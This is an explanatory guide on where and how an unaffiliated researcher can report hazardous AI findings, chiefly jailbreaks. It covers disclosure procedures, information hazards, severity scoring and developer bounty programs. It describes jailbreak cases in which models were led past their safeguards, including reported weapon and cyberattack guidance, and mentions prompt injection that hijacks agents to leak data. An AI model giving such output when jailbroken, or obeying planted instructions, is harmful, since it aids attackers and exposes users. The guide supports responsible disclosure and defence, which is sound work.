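# Where a Lone Researcher Can Send a Hazardous AI Finding

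## What counts as a hazardous AI finding, and how disclosure normally works

A hazardous AI finding is knowledge about an AI system, or produced with one, that could help someone cause serious harm if it spread. It may be a way of getting a chatbot to answer questions about weapons, or a mathematical result that weakens a cipher. Most procedures for handling such findings assume that the finder belongs to an institution, such as a company with a security team or a university with lawyers and review boards. Some finders don't. According to heise online's report *ChatGPT*, David Kuszmar, a freelance researcher, was studying how ChatGPT makes decisions in November 2024 when he came across a jailbreak by chance. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Kuszmar then had to work out for himself whom to tell.

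Reporting a flaw is usually the only way to get it fixed, but it also spreads knowledge of the flaw. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as that of a fission bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. Demonstrating that an idea can work also makes imitation more likely. An attention hazard arises when someone points out potent information that is already public, because this helps an adversary with countless options choose which few to try.

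Removing the working details from a report addresses the data hazard but perhaps no other hazard. The excuse that the information is all online already is also weaker than it sounds.

Bostrom did not conclude that silence is the safe default. He argued that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is worth having. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard was to carry on as though it did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers. His typology can help a finder notice a hazard but not weigh it, and he set aside how common or serious each type is.

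People who build reporting systems for AI use a different vocabulary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers tend to call conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard", while security professionals tend to call them a "vulnerability". A hazardous finding need not be a flaw. A design tool that works exactly as its makers intended may still be dangerous if misused, and that danger is hard to report on a form that requires the researcher to name the policy the tool violated.

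### Four kinds of finding

Who should receive a finding depends mainly on who can act on it. By that measure, there are four kinds of findings: a flaw in one company's model, a flaw that many models share, an artifact, and a result not tied to any product.

A flaw in one company's model is the easiest kind of finding to route. Kuszmar's jailbreak affected ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. Only OpenAI could change the model or the filters around it for every user at once, so it was the natural recipient.

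Other flaws affect many models. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, the first of which affected eight services from eight companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was published by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to the companies concerned. Each company could repair only its own service. Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, and that other parties may need to hear of it, including data providers, model hubs and app developers. Such flaws are sometimes called "universal", but the word has two meanings, and a finding can fit both. Longpre and Zhu's team use it for flaws that affect many systems, whereas jailbreak researchers mostly mean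 a technique that works across many harmful requests, possibly on a single model.

An artifact is a file that carries the hazard itself: model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a dataset, a design tool or working attack code. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which improvements to an open-source biological design tool meaningfully boost pathogen design. The finder can act first, by not uploading the file, followed by the tool's maintainers and whichever site hosts it. Once copies have spread, the people who matter are those who can prepare defenses. In the paper's example, governments track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures. A finder can describe a flaw without including the dangerous part, but an artifact works for anyone who has a copy, including the recipient.

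Some findings don't concern a particular product. Suppose a finder discovers an inexpensive change to training that makes almost any model much better at finding security holes, or uses a model to work out a faster attack on a cipher. In the case of the cipher, the standards body can revise its standard, programmers can replace the cipher in the software they maintain, and users can switch. The training change is worse because nobody can withdraw it. Developers and governments can at most prepare before others rediscover it.

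A finder may not know at first whether a problem is limited to one company. A jailbreak tested on only one model, for example, may also work on other companies' models.

### Coordinated disclosure in software security

Over decades, software security has settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as the way for outsiders to report dangerous flaws. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after an agreed delay. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes a process of gathering information from finders, coordinating how it is shared among stakeholders, and disclosing the flaw and its mitigations to stakeholders and the public.

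DARPA (1988), the US military's research agency, announced the center on 13 December 1988, after a self-replicating program had invaded many defense and research computers. DARPA reasoned that no single organization could keep enough expertise to respond alone. It wanted a standing network of contacts among technical experts, site managers, government officers and company executives, so that someone who discovered a problem could reach the people able to solve it.

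Disclosure now begins with a private report. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* distinguishes the finder, who discovers the flaw, from the reporter, who submits it, though they are often the same person. The report goes to the vendor (the company that makes the product) or, if necessary, to a coordinator, a body that passes it to every affected party.

The recipient then triages the report, checking that it is accurate and ranking it against the others in the queue. CERT/CC may decline even an accurate report because the flaw is minor or because it lacks the staff and time. If it accepts the report, it contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, the period during which the parties keep the flaw from the public. The embargo typically lasts 45 days and is negotiable.

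During the embargo, the vendor develops and tests a fix, with CERT/CC's help if needed. Where possible, they share the patch privately with downstream vendors whose products contain the faulty code. CERT/CC or the vendor assigns the flaw a number in a public catalogue, and CERT/CC shows the vendor and the reporter a draft advisory, usually a week or two before publication. The published advisory describes the flaw and explains how to get the patch or reduce the risk. The people who run the software then have to install the fix.

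A publication deadline keeps vendors from delaying indefinitely. Under a policy that took effect on 9 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) committed to publishing after a fixed delay whether or not the vendor had a patch, with exceptions for unusual circumstances such as active exploitation or an especially serious threat. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps that rule today. If a vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn downstream vendors, sends a reminder and then publishes. CERT/CC decides what appears on its own site, but the reporter still owns the information and may disclose it at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call the arrangement a hard-won compromise after a long struggle between researchers and vendors.

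### Where AI findings strain the model

This process assumes that an identifiable company is responsible for the flaw, that the company can fix it, and that users will want the fix. When these assumptions hold, publication does limited harm, because the advisory comes out with the fix and prompts people to apply it. None of the three assumptions holds for AI findings.

Repair is the most disputed part of disclosure. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) pointed out in *Securing AI* that data shapes a machine-learning model, so there is rarely a faulty line of code to fix. Their main example was image classifiers, which subtle noise can fool. In a competition to fix this weakness, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent. It needed extra training on more than a billion images, and the same sort of manipulation still fooled it more than half the time. OpenAI left a bug in its GPT-3 model unfixed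 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

Those examples are old and concern different systems from today's chatbots. Google nonetheless takes a similar view of jailbreaks. It says that a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programs are therefore the wrong way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree. They write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

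The two positions are closer than they look, since a developer can quickly block a reported technique without fixing the underlying weakness. Something similar seems to have happened with Kuszmar's finding. heise online reported that the jailbreak still worked with a few small additional tricks after OpenAI responded. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests why a detailed advisory is riskier for a jailbreak than for a patched software bug: readers may use the old jailbreak to develop a new one.

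Many companies do not regard a jailbreak as a reportable vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel. Model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it, was in scope 90% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks. A researcher who follows the software disclosure procedure exactly can still have a jailbreak report rejected at triage.

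Released weights raise a different problem because once people download a model, its developer cannot recall the copies running on their machines. The developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch. Lohn and Hoffman compared unpatchable models to old software such as Windows XP, which left Britain's National Health Service exposed in the 2017 WannaCry attack. The comparison is imperfect because a hospital with outdated software is the potential victim and wants to be safe, whereas someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has a reason to keep the unsafe copy.

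A flaw that affects many developers is harder for a coordinator to handle. For the two jailbreaks of 2025, CERT/CC notified four American and European developers and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. Notice therefore ranged from 50 days for the first group to 17 for X.

By the note's last revision, four days later, DeepSeek was the only one of the seven companies with a statement on file. It classified the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC also wrote in the note that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, so the companies may have done more than the statements on file show.

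Little of the usual procedure applies when there is no vendor. In March 2020 CERT/CC published a note on a weakness in gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. An attacker who can interact with a classifier trained this way can cause it to mislabel its inputs. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, so it recommended general precautions. It notified nobody, because the problem was in an algorithm rather than a product. Publication was easy to justify because researchers had been writing about such attacks for years. Publishing a new result of the same breadth would be harder to justify, since an advisory would reveal the idea without offering a fix. O'Brien and colleagues propose that "defenders" take the vendor's role. A coordinator inside the US government would pass reports of dangerous capabilities to agencies and others able to prepare, giving them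 as much time as possible before the public heard.

### What a lone researcher lacks

Kuszmar's jailbreak was the easiest kind of finding to report, a flaw with one obvious owner, but he still struggled to deliver it. According to heise online, which draws on his interview with the news site BleepingComputer, he contacted OpenAI soon after the discovery, and the company referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform that handles vulnerability reports. The FBI and other US authorities showed no interest. He tried OpenAI again, together with BleepingComputer, but that also failed. He then went to CERT/CC, which reached OpenAI and published its note on 30 January 2025.

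An affiliated researcher would probably have started with a contact. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release, and he knows people at others. Barton-Cooper had no such contact when he sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. But even Gleave finds that developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for fixes and do not promise to act.

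Institutions also provide legal advice. Longpre and Appel warn that a company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, can cover ordinary safety research. A university's lawyers can review those terms before the work begins, and any non-disclosure agreement before anyone signs it. A lone researcher typically first sees both documents after making the discovery.

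Many research institutions have a biosafety committee, a panel that reviews work with potentially dangerous biological material. A researcher who finds something alarming may be wrong about how dangerous it is, and can ask the committee for a second opinion without sending the details outside the institution. Someone working at home has no such committee, so they have to either judge the finding alone or tell a stranger about it.

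An institution can also store a dangerous file on a machine with restricted access and have staff watch for intruders, while a lone finder may have one laptop that backs up to a commercial cloud service every night. Bostrom's typology includes a "knowing-too-much hazard", the risk that having information makes someone a target. This risk is greatest for a person whose name is on the report and who has no security staff. Anonymity would help, but Longpre and Zhu's team found that only three of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed allow it.

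## Assessing and containing the finding before telling anyone

Before choosing a recipient, a finder has to keep the discovery from becoming more dangerous. At this stage the finder is the most likely source of a leak, perhaps through an automatic backup or harmful output generated as extra proof.

### Stopping, storing and logging

The finder should stop testing as soon as the flaw is clear. One answer the model should have refused is enough to show that a jailbreak works. Ten more answers about weapons might make the report look stronger, but they would also leave the finder with ten more dangerous documents to store and more to explain if the company questioned the account's activity.

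Finders are most tempted to continue when they want to know how far a technique reaches. Severity depends partly on reach, but the developer can test that with its own staff and controls, so the finder can write "not tested". The case for stopping is even stronger in biology. One contributor to an online discussion of biological risks strongly advised people not to try to generate hazards at all, even to test defenses.

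Next, the finder should keep the material from being copied or shared by pausing cloud backup, deleting any public links to the conversation and moving the files to an encrypted drive that stays unplugged. A private code repository is a poor place to store them because it puts a copy on another company's servers. If material is illegal to possess, the finder should not keep a copy, even as evidence.

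A dated log makes the report more credible. Anthropic's bug bounty program asks for detailed reports with reproducible steps and pays no reward if a report is too thin to reproduce the issue. The log should record the exact model and version, whether the researcher used the app or the developer interface, the settings, and the time and result of each attempt. The version matters because developers keep adjusting their filters, so a prompt that works now may fail a few days later. The log should include failed attempts because a technique that works the first time is more dangerous than one that needs fifty tries.

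The log should refer to the harmful text by file name and not include the text. A finder can also note the file's cryptographic hash, a short string computed from its contents. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the file has not changed. The log should list everyone who has seen any part of the finding.

### Checking what is already public

To check whether a technique is already known, a finder can search published research and CERT/CC's notes for its general class, without typing the working prompt into a search box. Asking on social media is a bad idea because it draws attention to the technique, creating what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

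The check should cover what other tools can do as well as what people have written, as an episode in June 2026 shows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong filters on cybersecurity requests. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, apparently extracting information useful for cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

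*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's examination of Amazon's report. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

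A lone finder can do a limited version of this check. If the model found a bug in the finder's own code, an ordinary scanner or an older model may find it too. If the output concerns weapons, running the same request on other models would only produce more of it, so the finder should leave that comparison to the recipient.

### Estimating severity

Security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent when the government acted against Fable 5. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores the jailbreak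 on four axes and adds the results.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability only | Many targets or types of attack |
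| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public |

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it because no fix is likely soon, because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other open findings, or because a particular output is dangerous enough by itself.

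*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the published examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a website's database, rates CJS-0 because common tutorials teach it.

Three further examples concern Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of them, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can. The capability gain is large because the attacker learns of a flaw that nobody else knows how to look for.

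The other axes could still lower the total score. Under the draft's rules, a technique that works only on this one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and it also scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The power to raise the level is meant for this situation. Anthropic's own example of an output that is severe by itself is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software.

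The third example moves the jailbreak to the present. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding drops to CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three examples, and only the tools available to everyone else change. A finder should therefore put a date on any severity estimate and expect it to become outdated.

Because of the discoverability axis, a finder lowers the score by keeping quiet and raises it by posting. Scoring a finding twice, once as things stand and once as if the technique were public, is useful because the difference gives a rough idea of how much harm a leak would add.

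### Where the scale stops

The CJS scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has no axis for whether anyone can recall a file after its release, although that largely determines how dangerous a set of weights or a design tool becomes. An assessor also couldn't use the scale to score a cheaper way to train dangerous abilities into a model, because that involves no jailbreak.

The scale fits biology badly for a different reason. It gives its top score for capability gain to output that matches or accelerates experts, and a lower score to output that only helps novices. That makes sense for hacking, where novices already have plenty of tools. With a pathogen, the worst outcome may be that many untrained people can do what only a few specialists could do before.

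A participant in another online discussion suggested a more suitable test, in which the researcher estimates how likely someone with school-level biology, six months and a modest budget would be to succeed with and without the finding. If the finding changes success from almost impossible to likely, it is extremely serious, even if it would teach an expert nothing.

The scale also does not account for where a model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious on a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems than on a customer service chatbot. CVSS had a similar weakness. Its scores do not reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected machine, so the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced it as the basis for federal repair mandates.

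Resilient Cyber also questions who should own the scale. Anthropic wrote the draft weeks after a jailbreak report led to two of its models being taken offline, and the rule that lowers scores most also supports Anthropic's account of that episode. The rule is still sensible, since a jailbreak that yields nothing new gives an attacker little. But the developer chooses the comparison tools, and that choice can decide the result. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body own the scale, such as OWASP, a software security organization. However, the article's author is a founding member of OWASP's own AI scoring project.

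Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS effort but see a wider problem in developers grading reports about their own products, often against rubrics that outsiders cannot read. Developers benefit from understating severity because they like to advertise models that withstand attack. One company may put a flaw in its top category while another has little interest in it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published rubrics for other catastrophic risks too, drawing on existing standards such as BioTIER.

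The industry has since moved closer to a common scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the companies being assessed still help set the grading rules.

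A CJS estimate is most useful to a lone finder for explaining a cyber jailbreak to a company in terms it may recognize. A low score is weak evidence that a cybersecurity finding is safe to publish, and it is no evidence for findings in other fields.

### The unilateralist's curse

A finder who has estimated the severity may conclude that publishing would do more good than harm. If other people hold the same finding, the finder has a statistical reason to distrust that conclusion. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want the best for everyone and can each take some step alone. In such a group, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the consequences.

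The idea comes from auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other participant valued the item less. Similarly, someone who releases information that everyone else has chosen to keep quiet may have overestimated the value of releasing it.

Suppose that N people hold a finding that would do net harm if it became public, and that each has a probability p of wrongly judging release to be beneficial. The chance that one particular person holds back is 1 − p. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one releases it is

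P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each person who holds the finding has a 5 percent chance of releasing it, independent of the others. Even if nobody is reckless, the chance that at least one of 20 holders releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p, the chance that one person wrongly releases the finding, from the size of people's errors. Each person's estimate is the true value of release plus a random error, and people release the finding when their estimate is above zero. If the true value is one unit below zero and errors typically measure one unit, p is about 16 percent. With four holders, the chance that at least one releases the finding is about 50 percent.

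The formula assumes that people err independently, but researchers who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, which usually makes the risk smaller than the formula implies. N is also hard to know, though for jailbreaks it is often larger than a finder would guess. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day in tests by the security vendor 0DIN. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Someone with an original mathematical result has less reason to assume that others already have it, although rivals may be close to finding it.

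#### Remedies

The paper's general advice is a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The paper describes several ways to do this.

Pooling evidence and reasoning among holders is often the best remedy for ordinary disagreements, but it works badly for hazardous information because it spreads the hazard. A lone finder may also not know who the other holders are.

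A second method needs no communication among the holders. Each person assumes that they are the most optimistic member of the group and that everyone else has decided against release, then asks whether release still looks worthwhile. Under the paper's assumptions, a sole holder should release the finding if they estimate the value of release to be above zero. With two holders the threshold rises to 0.54 units, and with four to 1 unit, the size of a typical error. According to the paper, people probably can't do this calculation in practice, because the value of a real decision rarely comes as a single number.

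People can also keep their own opinion but let a group or an institution decide what happens. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think most others in the same position would agree. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. A lone researcher can't convene a conference but can follow an established disclosure procedure or imagine how others in the same position would vote.

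#### Objections and the opposite error

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read them presumably thought a leak would do harm, so an imagined vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues raise this example against their own principle. They concede that history does not clearly support the principle, because mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. An online post titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on that concession.

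The paper gives two replies. People may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have backed Ellsberg. The second reply concedes a lot, since a finder who can choose the voters can choose the result. A better distinction is what the public could do with the information. Citizens could use the Pentagon Papers to judge their government, but few could do anything useful with a working attack.

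*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that people may already conform more than solitary reasoning would justify. If so, this instinct might cancel the unilateralist's curse, and deliberately deferring to others as well would make people too timid. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle of conformity would do harm in a group already strongly biased against acting alone.

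Excessive caution also does harm. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers never report the AI flaws they find, so companies can't fix them, while others tell one developer and overlook the rest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the opposite habit among jailbreakers, many of whom publish on X.

Bostrom and colleagues show that the same arithmetic applies when any one person can block a useful step. If 20 people who share a finding agree to warn the developer only if all consent, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 64 percent chance that someone will block the warning. A group of finders should therefore not require unanimity before making a private report. A sole finder cannot rely on anyone else's caution, and if that person says nothing, the defenders may learn of the flaw only when someone attacks.

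Publishing a finding and warning someone privately are separate decisions. Publication is irreversible and fully subject to the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to release the information. A private warning to the party that can fix the flaw exposes the information to far fewer people, so doubts about publishing are a poor reason to delay the warning.

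A researcher acting in good faith can make a mistake either by telling others about a finding or by staying silent. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction of unprecedented power. He decided to tell no one, correctly assuming that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set Britain's bomb project in motion. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat.

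### A second opinion without the details

Rotblat might have judged the German threat better with advice, but everyone who hears a finding in full becomes another person who could release it. At the 5 percent error rate used above, telling two advisers everything raises the chance of a wrongful release from 5 to 14 percent. A finder can avoid most of that increase by asking advisers about the consequences without describing the method.

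The CJS axes help here because a finder can use them to describe a jailbreak without revealing the prompt. The finder could tell a security specialist that a technique gets a public model to do a certain class of task, works on about half of attempts and does not seem to be online, then ask how much it would help a competent attacker. For a biological finding, the finder might ask how much harm would follow if a particular step became ten times cheaper. The adviser can judge how much the change matters without learning how to bring it about.

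When the idea itself is the hazard, even a vague question gives too much away. The finder has to ask only about the result, or ask the adviser how they would want to receive something sensitive. Pasting the material into a chatbot for an opinion doesn't solve the problem, because it sends the finding to another company's servers.

Even companies with large security teams seek outside opinions. Willison (2026) quotes an account in which Anthropic gave Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, the White House's report on the Fable 5 jailbreak and asked for her appraisal. She said the company was not paying her, but it still chose her, and a finder should be equally wary of choosing an adviser who is likely to agree.

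In online discussions, people who work on biosecurity have encouraged others to contact specialists with their concerns. One expected that specialists would much rather deal with a mistaken worry than see a serious one spread because somebody was too nervous to write. When a participant doubted that a famous scientist would answer a stranger, others replied that even a busy expert would probably pass the message to a suitable junior colleague. They advised leaving sensitive details out of the first message and arranging a safer way to talk if the expert wanted more. One suggested, as a general rule, choosing the form of disclosure that gives well-meaning people the greatest advantage over dangerous ones, usually something between silence and a public post.

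People agreed less on what to do if the expert confirms that a finding is terrible and has no fix. In one exchange, two people argued about an imagined scientist who discovers an easy way to make new pandemic viruses. The first wanted the scientist to follow the rules of software security by warning the health authorities, then publishing after about 90 days if they refused to engage. This person worried that governments would otherwise keep powerful knowledge to themselves and abuse it.

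The second participant replied that a deadline makes sense only if someone can use the time to finish a defense. Health authorities have worked on pandemic defense for decades without finishing, so publishing the recipe on day 91 would be as disastrous as publishing it on day one. The first participant eventually extended the 90 days, possibly to decades, and came to prefer explaining the method to governments rather than to everyone. Both were willing to let the public know that such research exists and is dangerous.

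The second participant had the better argument about the recipe. A publication date can hurry a reluctant company, but it doesn't help when nobody can yet fix the problem. A researcher who names a date in the first message may later have to choose between breaking a promise and releasing something terrible.

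## Reporting to the developer of the affected model

When a flaw affects one company's model, that company is the obvious first place to report it, but most developers built their reporting systems for ordinary software bugs. OpenAI runs a security bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that an exceptional critical vulnerability can now earn $172,000. Someone who gets an OpenAI model to explain how to grow a pathogen has to apply to a separate program, which pays $50,000 and requires a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that bars the signer from sharing specified information.

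The table lists the main routes by which four large developers take reports of jailbreaks. Meta is missing because its bounty excludes them.

| Route | Who can use it | What it accepts | Top reward | NDA | Telling other affected developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Mainly flaws in agents; jailbreaks only by exception | Not stated | None announced | Not addressed |
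| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000 | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic safety mailbox | Anyone | Any jailbreak | None stated | No | Allowed |
| Anthropic invitation-only program | Invited researchers | Universal jailbreaks on weapons | $25,000 (2025) | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic cyber program | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | None | No | Allowed |
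| Google in-product feedback | Any user | Any harmful response | None | No | Not addressed |
| SpaceXAI safety mailbox | Anyone | Any jailbreak | None stated | No | Not addressed |

In every case the company's own staff judge the report.

### OpenAI

The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March focused mainly on agents, AI products that take actions on a user's behalf. For example, an attacker might plant text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak private data. OpenAI accepts reports of such attacks if they work at least half the time. It also accepts reports of leaked proprietary OpenAI information and of ways to evade account bans.

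Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may still reward an out-of-scope flaw if it opens a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition makes it harder for some of the worst jailbreaks to qualify, because they exploit something general about the model and have no discrete fix. A finder who wants to use the exception should suggest a specific change that would block the technique. Choosing the wrong form is a smaller problem, because OpenAI's safety and security teams pass reports between their two programs.

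The private program covers biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed on all five would earn $25,000, and OpenAI could pay less for partial success. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward. It said only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after 27 July and that it would tell the program's researchers about later changes. An outsider with a jailbreak for a newer model may therefore have to ask whether it qualifies.

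Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. OpenAI also invites people from a vetted list of biology testers. The announcement gives no selection criteria, so a lone researcher can't tell how much lacking an affiliation matters. In the April round, OpenAI kept unsuccessful applications on file for later cohorts, which doesn't help someone who already has a working jailbreak and wants to report it now.

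Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the program covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only biology. Someone with a jailbreak for chemical weapons would have to try the exception in the public program.

The terms of the April round stated: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Read literally, that includes OpenAI's replies, so a participant whose report OpenAI rejected could not publish the rejection or show it to another expert.

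### Anthropic

Anthropic runs its general bounty on HackerOne, a platform for such programs. Under the policy of 7 May 2026, the bounty covers infrastructure and code, and the company asks people to email jailbreaks to the mailbox "modelbugbounty". Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists a different mailbox for jailbreaks, "usersafety". The address in the newer policy is the better guess. A finder who is unsure can send a short message to both addresses, leaving out the jailbreak prompt, and ask which team should receive the details.

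Anyone can write to these mailboxes without signing anything, but it is less clear what they can expect in return. In its bounty policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to protect the reporter's name. But it makes those promises for vulnerabilities and excludes jailbreaks from the program, so they may not apply to an emailed jailbreak. The bounty also excludes residents of countries under US sanctions and anyone who demands payment as a condition of disclosure. A finder should not demand payment before handing over a jailbreak either, since that could look like extortion.

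Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, and its older policy asks for a separate report to each affected organization. But researchers may not tell any other third party that a vulnerability even exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can. Neither policy makes an exception for government agencies. Anthropic has sole discretion to decide whether a vulnerability exists, and it describes no appeal process. If Anthropic rejects a report, the finder should ask for written confirmation that they are free to discuss it.

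The invitation-only program covers weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised that to $25,000 for jailbreaks that defeated its unreleased CBRN filters. The company wanted experienced testers or people who had already shown skill at jailbreaking. It said it kept the program closed so that it could give participants timely feedback. A successor opened on 22 May 2025 and continued to take applications.

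On the same day, Anthropic began accepting reports from people who find universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or other public forums. Oddly, this means that someone who notices another person's jailbreak on X has a dedicated reporting channel, while someone who discovers one privately has to seek an invitation or use the general mailbox.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in the weapons program may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent".

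Anthropic's third route, an unpaid HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, is much more open. Anthropic launched it in July 2026, after the government had forced the company to withdraw the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without an NDA, tell other affected developers and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

A finder can check before reporting whether a jailbreak is likely to interest the reviewers, because Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's filters should block. Ransomware and other malware are at the top. The company also wants to block exploit writing, even though security professionals do it legitimately. It is much less concerned about the model finding vulnerabilities that other tools can also find, and it doesn't count a trick that reveals the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as a cybersecurity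 risk.

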